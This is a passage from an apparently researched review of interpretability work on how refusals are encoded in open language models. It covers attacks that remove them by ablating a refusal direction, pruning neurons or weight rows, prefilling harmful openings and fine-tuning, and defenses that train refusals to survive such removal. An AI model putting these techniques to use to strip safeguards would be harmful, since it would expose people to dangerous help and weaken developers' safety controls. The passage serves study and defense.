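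Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, used the same tool on two small Gemma and Llama models and found signs that some features act as backups for others. For each harmful request, they searched for a set of features whose removal turned a refusal into an answer. Many features in these sets, including 77 of the 110 found in the Llama model, were inactive on the requests for which they seemed to matter. Removing an inactive feature should have no effect, but when the researchers removed only the active ones, the Llama model answered 372 of 861 requests, down from about 600. They propose that some features stay dormant until others are removed, then switch on and restore the refusal.

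In a control test, removing the same number of randomly chosen active features produced no successes in the Llama model and five in the Gemma model, so the choice of features mattered. The meaning of the features is less certain, because many seemed to concern punctuation or programming, and two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn largely different features.

### Why removing one direction can be enough

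Removing a single direction can stop a refusal that depends on many features. Suppose a model has separate features for violence, theft and invasion of privacy. When active, each feature pushes the activation 4 units in a shared direction and 1 unit in a direction of its own, and the model refuses when the total push is more than 3. Removing the shared direction leaves each feature with a push of only 1, so all three kinds of refusal stop. The features remain distinct, but they have lost the shared component through which they affected the reply.

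Removing the violence feature alone would do less, because another feature might respond to the same request and push the activation in the same direction. If these backup features write to the same direction, removing it throughout the network erases their contribution too. This would explain how models can have backup features and still be vulnerable to the removal of one direction.

The example also fits the results of Joad and colleagues. Adding the northward signal makes the model refuse any request, while the smaller sideways part affects the style of the refusal. A direction computed from one kind of refusal includes that kind's sideways part, but one computed from a mixture of kinds is closer to due north. Real models are more complicated than the example. Wollschläger and colleagues found independent directions, which suggests that some refusal signals don't pass through the common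 direction at all. A direction that suppresses most refusals is therefore a sufficient set, and the same model may contain several others.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined what the refusal direction represents. They read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the reply, after the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn.

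Harm and refusal usually occur together, so the model's mistakes were the most useful cases for telling the two apart. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were similar to those for other harmful requests. Just before the reply, they were similar to those for requests the model answers. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. The activations thus reflected harm at the first point and the model's decision to answer or refuse at the second.

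The team then computed a harmfulness direction from the first point. Adding it to harmless requests made the model refuse them, as adding the refusal direction did. To distinguish the effects of the two directions, the team followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

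This result has another possible explanation. In a comment on the researchers' post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly promotes words associated with refusal, including "No". If so, the direction could have kept the answer at "No" regardless of what the model represented about harm. The change to "Certainly" is stronger evidence, because a direction that only promoted refusals would not produce it.

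Because of this separation, a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harm signal. The team then used the harm signal to detect harmful requests. On prompts that used persuasion to get a Qwen2 model to comply, this detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text.

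The signal also remains available while a model writes a harmful answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) interrupted models' replies and inserted the formatting tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn. A probe on the activations at those tokens distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy in several model families, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Because the context already contains part of a harmful answer, the probe may be detecting harm in the reply as well as in the request. Models with strong safety training could also use the signal, since inserting the tokens usually made them stop and refuse.

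Since jailbreaks can exploit the gap between recognizing harm and refusing, *HARC* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together.

### What pretraining contributes

Models may also learn to recognize harm and to refuse at different stages of training. According to *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024), a model's early layers distinguish malicious requests from normal ones using ethical concepts learned in pretraining. Safety training then links that distinction, in the middle layers, to the words that begin a refusal or an answer.

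Kazemi and colleagues found support for this account in four Qwen3 models whose base versions are public. In each trained model, they had identified a neuron that strongly affects refusals. The same neuron in the base model already responded differently to harmful and harmless requests. In three of the four base models, it responded to the harmful words, while in the trained models it responded at the formatting tokens just before the reply. Safety training seems to have moved the neuron's response to the point where the model generates its first word.

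Pretraining may also provide part of the refusal mechanism. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. For one Qwen and one Gemma model, they also applied the chat version's refusal direction to the base version, where it could both cause and suppress refusals. Chat training had apparently strengthened a mechanism that was already present.

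That mechanism might come from chatbots, because web pages collected in recent years contain many conversations with ChatGPT, including its refusals. The team therefore tested LLaMA 1, whose training data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In that model, by contrast, the evidence suggested that chat training had done more than reinforce an existing mechanism. In a comment under *Base LLMs refuse too*, one of the researchers reported that Pythia, an older base model with a documented training set, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the two speakers. It refused all of them, though often incompetently, when the prompt described a polite AI assistant.

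A base model can thus imitate a refusing assistant even without ChatGPT's refusals in its training data, but how often it does so depends heavily on the prompt. There is stronger evidence that pretraining teaches a model to distinguish harmful from harmless text than that it produces a ready-made refusal mechanism. A model could plausibly learn that distinction without reading a chatbot's refusal, because older web text discusses crime and danger at length.

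### The first few words of a reply

Safety training may only need to supply the opening words of a refusal if the base model already distinguishes harmful requests and can continue a refusal once it has begun. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* by beginning base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". This reduced the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests from 68.6% to 2.1% for the base version of the smaller Llama 2 model, and from 85.4% to 1.0% for a Gemma base model.

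They then compared base models with their safety-trained versions. For each position in a set of harmful replies, they measured how much the two models' probabilities for the next token differed. The differences were large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Qi, Panda and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. It can look safe in ordinary tests because of how the probability of a reply breaks down:

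P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(rest of the reply, given that opening)

Suppose training lowers the probability that a reply begins with a harmful opening from 0.5 to 0.001, but leaves the probability that the model continues from that opening at 0.9. The probability of the full harmful reply falls from 0.45 to 0.0009. But if anything makes the reply begin with the harmful opening, the model still continues it 90% of the time, as it did before training. In the smaller Llama 2 chat model, attack success rose from near zero to 42% when researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and to 57% when they supplied the first 40.

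Fine-tuning also undoes refusals at the start of the reply. When the team trained this model on 100 harmful examples, attack success rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six weight updates, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed the most. Penalizing changes to those probabilities kept attack success at 4.6% after the full training run, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. Like a weight freeze, the penalty works only where the defender controls the training.

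The finding fits with the work on directions. The two chat models that Qi, Panda and colleagues studied opened about 96% of their replies to harmful requests with the same few phrases. Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal just before the reply, where the model chooses such a phrase. According to Prakash and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues also observed that the probability of "I" as the first word closely tracks whether removal succeeds. A direction could therefore control refusals largely by controlling a handful of words.

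Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest two reasons why training stays shallow. First, people who write example replies almost never write one that starts to help with a crime and then switches to a refusal. Second, during reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Training changes the weights most where the model's prediction is poor. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's raw score has size 1 − p. At the start of a refusal, p might be 0.05, which gives a slope of size 0.95. After "I cannot help with", the base model already gives a high probability to words that continue the refusal. If p is 0.9 there,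 the slope has size 0.1, so training on these later words changes the model much less.

Their formal proof assumes that p gets close to 1 later in the reply. In two Llama base models, p rose sharply after the first few tokens but leveled off at around 0.5, since a refusal can be worded in many ways. The measurements therefore support a weaker version of the argument, in which later tokens still contribute. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a different explanation that doesn't depend on how predictable refusals are. Early tokens affect the prediction of every later token, so the weights that process them receive a training signal from many positions at once.

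One remedy is to teach models to refuse partway through an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues gave the Llama 2 chat model extra training on replies that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. When attackers supplied the first 40 tokens of a reply, their success rate fell from 57% to 4.5%, with little loss of quality in ordinary replies. The model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, although less so in several cases.

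Zhang and colleagues later tested much longer openings on newer models. An opening of 25 tokens from a harmful answer cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in a range of models, including gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing after longer openings, but its refusal rate was below 25% after 100 tokens. A Gemma model with the extra recovery training still refused about half of the requests after 500 tokens, while the same model without that training refused almost none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deeper training mostly moves the point of failure further into the reply.

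Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is the wrong target, because a model tends to continue whatever its recent text has started, and a reply can turn harmful even after a long, proper refusal. They propose training models to recover from harmful text at any position. Because the start of a reply has an outsized influence, *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains the model to begin by assessing the request and stating a decision, which then governs the rest of the reply. The effect of training is spread across the assessment and peaks near the decision, so the model's safety no longer depends on a stock phrase in the first few tokens.

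## Tests of whether the scores find the mechanism

If deleting a high-scoring set of weights stops a model's refusals, then changing those weights was enough to stop refusals in that model on those requests, but the weights may not be the refusal mechanism.

### Two routes to the same refusal

Suppose a model has two routes to refusal, either of which is enough on its own. Route A responds to dangerous words, through steps A1 and A2. Route B responds to a harmful purpose, through steps B1 and B2.

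| Deleted | Route A | Route B | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Broken | Works | Yes |
| B2 | Works | Broken | Yes |
| A1 and B1 | Broken | Broken | No |
| A2 and B2 | Broken | Broken | No |

Either route can produce a refusal alone, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. A researcher who deleted the four steps one at a time would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

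Deleting A1 and B1 together stops the refusals, so that set is sufficient for someone who wants to remove them. Deleting A2 and B2 also works, so the set isn't unique. It also isn't the whole mechanism, because half of each route is still in the model. The backup features that Prakash and colleagues found suggest that real models have some redundancy of this kind.

Edits that add a signal can be even less informative about location than deletions. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model, using probes to choose 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. A simple edit to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

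Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five each matched the best result, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

Stopping refusals by deleting the chosen weights, when deleting random ones does not, is more informative than stopping them with an optimized edit. A deletion can only remove what is already in the model, while an optimized edit can add a new signal from many different places. But the comparison with random deletions can't show that the chosen weights are the only set whose deletion would stop refusals.

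### Checking the scores by deletion

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tested scoring methods by deleting the weight-matrix rows that each method ranked lowest or highest. A row is all the weights that produce one number in the matrix's output. If the scores are right, deleting the lowest-scoring rows should do little harm, while deleting the highest-scoring rows should ruin the model.

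They compared seven rankings on five base models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Two rankings came from attribution methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the output and divides the credit for it among components, working backward one layer at a time. Integrated gradients adds up slopes at several points between zero and the actual value, so it doesn't assume, as SNIP does, that the slope is constant. A third ranking combined these two. The other four used random order, the size of the weights, average activation, and a version of Wanda that adds up the scores within each row.

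The team measured damage by perplexity, which is about 13 to 17 for the two smallest models before any deletion. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones. The table shows perplexity for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model after the team deleted 30% of its rows.

| Ranking | Lowest-scoring rows deleted | Highest-scoring rows deleted |
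|---|---|---|
| Both attribution methods combined | 66 | 1.5 million |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1.4 million |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 830 | 8.3 million |
| Average activation | 140,000 | 930,000 |
| Wanda, added up by row | 360,000 | 980,000 |
| Random order | 760,000 | 650,000 |
| Weight size | 1.1 million | 2.0 million |

A model with a perplexity in the hundreds of thousands has collapsed, so the differences among the largest numbers mean little. The useful comparison is in the middle column, where the attribution methods did far better than the rest. Even so, they didn't find 30% of the model that could be removed without serious damage. With the combined ranking, average accuracy on eight ordinary tests fell from 0.67 to 0.39, compared with about 0.3 for collapsed models.

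In two of the five models, deleting the rows that Wanda ranked lowest did more damage than deleting those it ranked highest. Wei and colleagues used Wanda on individual weights, so this failure may not apply to their experiments.

A ranking that barely changes when recomputed from different examples can still be wrong, though researchers sometimes trust it for that stability. Eswar and colleagues compared rankings computed from 8 text samples with rankings computed from 128. The correlation between the two was 0.9998 for Wanda, 0.994 for average activation and 0.913 for layer-wise relevance propagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation was the least stable method tested, but it was much better at identifying rows that could be removed from the model. Wanda's scores depend on the weights, which stay fixed, and on typical input sizes, which may vary little between texts.

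### Installing refusals

A method that finds generally important rows may still fail to find the ones that matter for refusing. Eswar and colleagues therefore tried to make four chat models refuse more, by deleting rows that pushed them toward complying with harmful requests. They started from the raw scores that a model gives to possible first tokens:

refusal margin = average score of refusal openings − average score of compliant openings

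"Unfortunately" opens a refusal and "Sure" opens a compliant answer. The team looked for rows that lowered the margin between the two words more on harmful requests than on similar harmless ones, and gave lower scores to rows that ordinary language depends on.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, deleting rows chosen by attribution raised the refusal rate for requests involving hate or crime to 82–95%. The edited model refused at most 8% of the matching harmless requests. Deleting rows chosen by average activation instead cut refusals of hate requests from 48.8% to 12.4%, even though that ranking was stable.

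An edit might work only because it deletes rows at the right depth in the network. To test this, the team deleted as many rows from each layer as the edit had, but chose them at random. They did this three times for each subject and compared the results with those of edits based on layer-wise relevance propagation in the same Llama model. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model refused.

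| Subject | Rows chosen by attribution | Random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4 | 27.4 |
| Crime | 92.6 | 26.4 |
| Adult content | 49.8 | 4.3 |
| Medical | 76.8 | 0.3 |
| Legal | 56.0 | 0.5 |

The choice of rows within each layer clearly mattered. The medical and legal results are weaker evidence, because those edits deleted about 10% of all rows and left the model unable to do school mathematics. Random deletions on that scale also broke the model, and a broken model is unlikely to produce a proper refusal.

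The hate and crime edits had smaller side effects, but they still lowered accuracy in school mathematics by 22 to 34 percentage points and raised refusals on a harder test of harmless requests from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

The two attribution methods installed refusals through largely different rows. In all four models, their top 1% of rows overlapped by 3% to 6% on the Jaccard index. Two lists of 100 rows with that overlap would share about 6 to 11 rows. This is roughly ten times the overlap expected by chance, so the methods partly agree, but neither list can be the one set of rows that controls refusal. The better method also varied by model. Integrated gradients did better in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, while the two methods split the comparisons evenly on the larger Llama and the Qwen model.

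Eswar and colleagues claim that their chosen rows are sufficient and that the result is specific to those rows, but they explicitly don't claim that the rows are necessary or unique. Their evidence on removing refusals is indirect. In the two-route example, strengthening either route could install refusals, but removing them requires breaking both. Finding many ways to install refusals therefore doesn't prove there are as many ways to remove them.

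*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) gives a reason to check the direction of an effect as well as its size. It compared attribution scores for 116 sparse-autoencoder features with the effects of steering those features. The scores had a correlation of only about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect, and they barely predicted its direction.

### Locating a fact and changing it

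Research on factual knowledge had already shown that you can find where a model carries information and still not know where to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

They located each fact by causal tracing. In one example, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" reduces the probability to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few layers at a time and see how much of the probability returns:

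tracing effect = (restored probability − noisy probability) ÷ (original probability − noisy probability)

If restoring the activations at certain layers raises the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect there is 0.5, so those activations recover half of the probability lost to the noise.

Hase and colleagues then edited the weights in different layers to make the model give a false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect for each fact raised this only to 94.8%.

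The main editing method may have been too effective for a fair test, since it succeeded over 96% of the time in every layer tested except the last. But tracing did little better with three other methods, or when the goal was to erase a fact instead of replacing it, and explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success in any combination. The researchers suggest that an edit in one layer can override information gathered in others, because all the layers add to the same stream.

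Later work suggests that tracing is better at finding a general region than a precise location. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced a model's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is, using three differently worded prompts, and got three different layers. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared models that write from left to right with models that fill in masked words in any order. In both types, the best layers for editing were in the same broad part of the network as the traced layers but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits directly.

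Researchers who want to erase knowledge from a model face a similar problem. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used controlled experiments to test the assumption that finding and changing specific parameters effectively removes unwanted knowledge. They concluded that the assumption doesn't hold.

Nobody knows where an ordinary model really stores a fact, which complicates all this work. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting knowledge in known places. They trained two models on the personal details of invented people and let each group of profiles change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then tried to make the models forget some of the people and checked which weights had changed.

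The location score is the probability that a weight holding the target knowledge ranks above another weight when weights are ranked by how the erasure method changed them. Guessing gives 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a method given their location in the weights scored 0.915. The existing method still suppressed the addresses nearly as well.

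The methods' results differed when the researchers trained the models on other people's details and asked about the forgotten ones again. Models treated with the method that was given the right weights leaked the fewest email addresses, but for numerical details such as phone numbers they were no more resistant than those treated with the best existing method. Knowledge may also be more widely spread in real models than in these artificial ones.

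Locating the mechanism accurately matters more for erasing dangerous knowledge than for removing refusals. After a developer erases knowledge from an open-weight model, someone else may train it back in. Someone who removes refusals from their own copy only needs them to stay off in that copy, so an edit that misses most of the mechanism can be good enough.

### Why the headline numbers don't form a ranking

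Different papers report stopping refusals by removing 3% of a model's weights, one neuron, or one direction. These numbers count different things, so they don't show steady progress toward a smaller target. The table roughly estimates how many weights each kind of edit changes.

| Edit | Weights changed |
|---|---|
| 3% of weights in the smaller Llama 2 model | 200 million |
| One direction erased throughout the same model | 2 billion |
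| One rank removed from one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix | 17 million |
| One MLP neuron in the smaller Llama 2 model | 12,000 |
| 1% of rows in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model | At least 56 million |

Erasing one direction changes about ten times as many weights as the 3% edit, though it changes most of them only slightly. However, specifying the direction takes only 4,096 numbers, while specifying the 3% edit takes a list of 200 million weights. Neither the number of weights changed nor the amount of information needed to specify the edit is the true size of the refusal mechanism.

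The percentages can also have different denominators. Fifty neurons might be 0.014% of a model's MLP neurons, which isn't the same as 0.014% of its weights. Researchers stop searching at different points, and those who aim for the highest attack success may delete more than those who look for the smallest working set. A fair comparison would apply several kinds of edit to one model, use the same requests and judge, and report the loss of ability alongside the loss of refusals.

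### When a missing refusal is not an answer

Even a fair comparison of sizes would be misleading if the edits didn't produce harmful answers. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for neurons that control refusals in Qwen3-4B, a chat model with 4 billion parameters. They compared the neurons' activations on harmful requests with those on slightly altered versions of the same requests:

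neuron score = change in activation × effect on the preference for a refusal opening

Deleting 50 of the model's 350,208 MLP neurons, selected using the scores, reduced its preference for refusal openings by 57% on 200 harmful requests that weren't used to find the neurons. Deleting 50 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect, so by this measure the selected neurons were important to that preference.

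The neurons mostly controlled how the model declined, rather than whether it did. Deleting them changed the format of about 80% of its replies to 520 harmful requests. In 296 cases, the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the act was illegal and unethical, but gave no practical help. Another 96 replies were unclear, and some of these began an article or story before changing course. The researchers classified only three replies as harmful compliance, and all three included disclaimers.

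A check that looked only for phrases such as "I'm unable to assist" could count the 296 warnings as successful attacks, which alone would give an attack success rate of 57%, compared with the 0.6% the researchers classified as compliance. In a smaller test in the paper, the same deletion turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. That test used short replies and may have counted warnings as compliance, which would explain much of the difference.

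Liu and colleagues argue that the 50 neurons form a thin layer of refusal wording over more robust warnings from pretraining. The warnings survived the deletion of 500 neurons, but this shows only that deleting those particular neurons wasn't enough to get harmful answers. Kazemi and colleagues report success with one neuron in several models, including some from the same Qwen3 family, so a different choice of neurons may be much more effective.

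The selected neurons also depended on how the researchers defined a refusal. When they represented it by an entirely different opening word, only 30% of the original neurons remained in the top 50. The list was much more stable when they kept the words but changed the requests, and two random halves of the data shared 47 of their top 50 neurons. Here too, a ranking's stability across requests could give too much confidence in it.

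Results also varied across models. Deleting the selected neurons did not change one Gemma 2 model's preference for refusing. In the Llama models, standard slope-based methods found more effective neurons than the new method. In a Qwen 2.5 model, none of the 50 selected neurons were among the weights that chat training had noticeably changed, so the neurons whose deletion weakens refusals can be in different places from the weights that training changes.

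Phrase checks can also count a reply as a refusal when it actually helps. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) checks for 30 refusal phrases, which would miss the help in a reply that apologizes and then gives the instructions.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a judge that measures a model's ability to help as well as its willingness, and found that earlier automated methods greatly overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human judgments. Nguyen and colleagues used this judge to rate how convincing and specific replies were. The judge is instructed to give the higher rating when unsure.

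Those ratings still don't establish that an answer is correct. Detailed instructions with one wrong step could sound convincing and be useless.

Automated judges can also become unreliable when replies differ from those they were designed for. A human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that leading judges did no better on average than a coin flip under adversarial test conditions. Judging errors accounted for some of the apparent success of attacks that try a request many times. The audit didn't cover models with deleted weights, whose half-refusals and damaged text could cause further errors. People who know the subject need to check at least a sample of such a model's answers to find out whether it gives real help.

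## Training refusals to survive targeted removal

Before releasing a model, a developer can run the same attribution methods an attacker would use. Several defenses from 2026 find the components that refusals depend on, disable them during training, and reward the model for refusing anyway. Training therefore has to produce refusals without those components. The developer then switches them back on.

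A model that had one route to refusal should then have two, and an attacker has to break both. If an attack breaks each of n routes with probability q, and the routes fail independently, then

chance that refusals stop = q^n

If an attacker has a 50% chance of disabling any one refusal route (q = 0.5), the chance of disabling all five is about 3%, assuming the routes are independent. But they may not be. If all five write to the same refusal direction, removing that direction disables them all.

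### Deleting neurons and training around the gap

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, apply this idea to neurons. They locate the neurons with a pruning attack they had helped design, which compares activations on closely matched harmful and harmless requests. In each of five rounds, the attack deletes the highest-scoring neurons and rescores the rest, which can expose backup neurons that matter only once the first ones are gone.

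They then freeze the located neurons, delete the highest-scoring fifth and start training. At regular intervals they delete another fifth, until none are left. Deleting them all at the start would leave the model with little safety behavior to build on and weaken its general ability.

The training method is direct preference optimization, a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each example consists of a request, a preferred reply such as a refusal, and a rejected reply such as a harmful answer. A frozen copy of the model serves as a reference:

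preference margin = log(preferred reply's probability ÷ its probability in the reference) − log(rejected reply's probability ÷ its probability in the reference)

Training increases this margin. If it doubles the probability of the refusal and halves the probability of the harmful answer, the margin rises from 0 to about 1.4. Doubling both probabilities would leave it at 0. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko used 1,000 pairs about safety. For at least the two Llama models, they added 1,000 pairs with harmless requests, where the refusal was the rejected reply.

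When training ends, the deleted neurons are restored with their original weights. The finished model has the same structure as before and needs no extra computation to run.

### Results on four models

The team tested models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A judge rated each reply to a harmful request from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing answer). The table gives average scores for the original model before the arrow and the defended model after it. The fifteen-round column covers only defended models.

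| Model | Pruning, five rounds | Pruning, fifteen rounds | A second pruning attack | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

Every score fell, including those for attacks not used in training. The fifteen-round test removes three times as many neurons as the five-round test. It uses each request's highest score from any round, so extra rounds can't lower the result. In the larger Llama model, the score more than doubled but stopped rising after ten rounds. In the Qwen model, it was still rising at fifteen, so the test doesn't show where it would level off.

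The Qwen model also shows that the protection can be uneven. It resisted the first pruning attack and the removal of the refusal direction, but the second pruning attack, which uses probes to choose neurons, still scored 0.44. Many of the new routes the training built in this model seem to share neurons that the probes can find.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also tried ten ways of rewording 440 unsafe requests, none of which they had used in training. After the defense, the average attack success rate fell from 42% to 13% in the Gemma model, from 48% to 18% in the larger Llama, from 53% to 33% in the smaller Llama and from 69% to 27% in the Qwen model. Some rewordings remained effective. Citing an expert's approval still worked on the Qwen model 58% of the time, down from 94%, while the success rate of role play fell from 52% to 7%.

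The defense had little effect on four of the five tests of general ability, where no model lost more than 3.7 percentage points. On the fifth, TruthfulQA, scores rose by 9 to 14 points. Arditi and colleagues had found that removing the refusal direction lowered scores on this test, so it may partly measure a tendency to reject dubious claims, which refusal training strengthens. None of the five tests covers programming or following detailed instructions.

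Strengthening a model's refusals can also make it reject harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. The team measured this with 100 harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python program. The refusal rate rose from 2% to 4% in the Gemma model, stayed at 4% in the smaller Llama and fell to 1% in the other two. However, the training data included other requests from the same benchmark, so over-refusal could be worse on unfamiliar kinds of harmless requests.

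Further experiments on the Gemma model separated the effect of deleting neurons from that of the extra training. Preference training without any deletion reduced the five-round score from 0.71 to 0.52, and deleting random neurons during training gave 0.50. Deleting all the located neurons at once gave 0.38, compared with 0.23 for deleting them gradually. Preference training alone therefore accounts for about 40% of the improvement, and gradually deleting the located neurons accounts for most of the rest. Training for twice as long gave a worse score of 0.32.

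### Masking, freezing and strengthening neurons

Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, disable neurons only while the model trains on harmful requests. They locate the neurons once, using probes, and then train on pairs of requests. For the harmful request in each pair, they set the located neurons' activations to zero and train the model to refuse. For the harmless request, they leave every neuron on and train the model to give the same probabilities as a frozen copy of the original. The two parts go into a single update:

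loss = a × refusal loss with neurons off + b × difference from the original model on harmless answers

The constants a and b set the balance between the two goals. Unlike Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, the team disables all the located neurons from the start and lets every weight change. This may work because half of every update uses the undamaged model, so the model keeps training on its normal answers. Training used 600 pairs and usually took less than an hour on one GPU, though the method needs enough memory for two copies of the model.

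SafeNeuron, a 2026 method by Zhaoxin Wang and colleagues, leaves the located neurons on but freezes them during preference training. Any improvement has to come from other weights. But the frozen neurons can still produce refusals during training, so the other weights receive a weaker training signal than they would if those neurons were off.

*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (2025) describes another method, which strengthens the neurons that already support refusals instead of looking for alternatives. The paper reports that these neurons make up less than 1% of parameters. The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests each model answered after a pruning attack that located the neurons again.

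| Model | Original | Neurons strengthened | SafeNeuron | Mask2Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 279 | 273 | 183 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 270 | 258 | 56 | 44 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 236 | 166 | 20 | 7 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 261 | 214 | 54 | 1 |
| Gemma, 7B | 210 | 211 | 23 | 30 |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 272 | 69 | 1 |

Strengthening the neurons helped little in most of these models, as would be expected if the attack deletes whatever the defense has strengthened. Mask2Shield did best in every row except Gemma's. Across all ten models in the study, it reduced successful attacks from a range of 80–279 to a range of 1–44.

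The comparison with SafeNeuron is less certain because Ying and colleagues copied the two middle columns from the SafeNeuron paper instead of running those defenses themselves. For a small DeepSeek model, they measured 80 successful attacks on the undefended model, while the copied figure for the SafeNeuron version is 270. A defense is unlikely to have made the model that much easier to attack, so the two teams' tests probably differed.

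The evidence that masking matters is stronger. Ying and colleagues repeated the training on three models without the mask, and again with a mask of the same size over random neurons. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the pruning attack succeeded 225 times without a mask, 217 times with a random mask and 4 times with the chosen mask. The other two models showed the same pattern. Dropping the harmless half of the training kept attack success low but put refusal phrases in 27 to 73 of 100 answers to school mathematics problems, compared with none when both halves were used.

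The effect on ability varied by model. Accuracy in school mathematics fell from 33% to 26% in the Gemma model and from 90% to 88% in Phi-4, but rose from 74% to 79% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Targeted neuron tuning also uses attribution, but to choose which neurons to retrain. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks*, developed a scoring method for open-ended replies, which have no single correct answer to measure a loss against. They found some neurons that several kinds of jailbreak exploit, and others that hinder safety training when developers fine-tune them indiscriminately. Fine-tuning only the neurons relevant to a given attack made more than 90% of replies safe, and in some cases almost all of them, while preserving performance on general tasks. Those figures are for jailbreak prompts, which don't change the model's weights. The method has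 no step that disables neurons, so these results don't imply that its refusals would survive pruning.

### Training without the refusal direction

A developer can apply the same idea to directions. Refusal-feature adversarial training, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the refusal direction from a model's activations during training and teaches the model to refuse without it. A later method, DeepRefusal, removes the direction at random points in the network and trains the model to recover from a harmful opening to its response. Coalson and Hong could not reliably reproduce the first method's published results, so they used DeepRefusal for comparison in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026).

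They argue that removing one direction at a time can leave a model with a single point of failure, because training may just move refusals to another direction. Their own method therefore keeps a list of directions. It finds a direction that controls refusals, adds it to the list and trains the model to refuse with every direction on the list removed. It repeats this process ten times, searching the updated model each time, while a second part of the training keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

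In a Llama 3 model trained with the list, removing all ten directions together raised attack success to only 1%. In another copy, trained by removing only the newest direction each time, the same test raised it to 97%. That copy had learned several directions that could each cause refusals, but it had not learned to refuse when all of them were removed.

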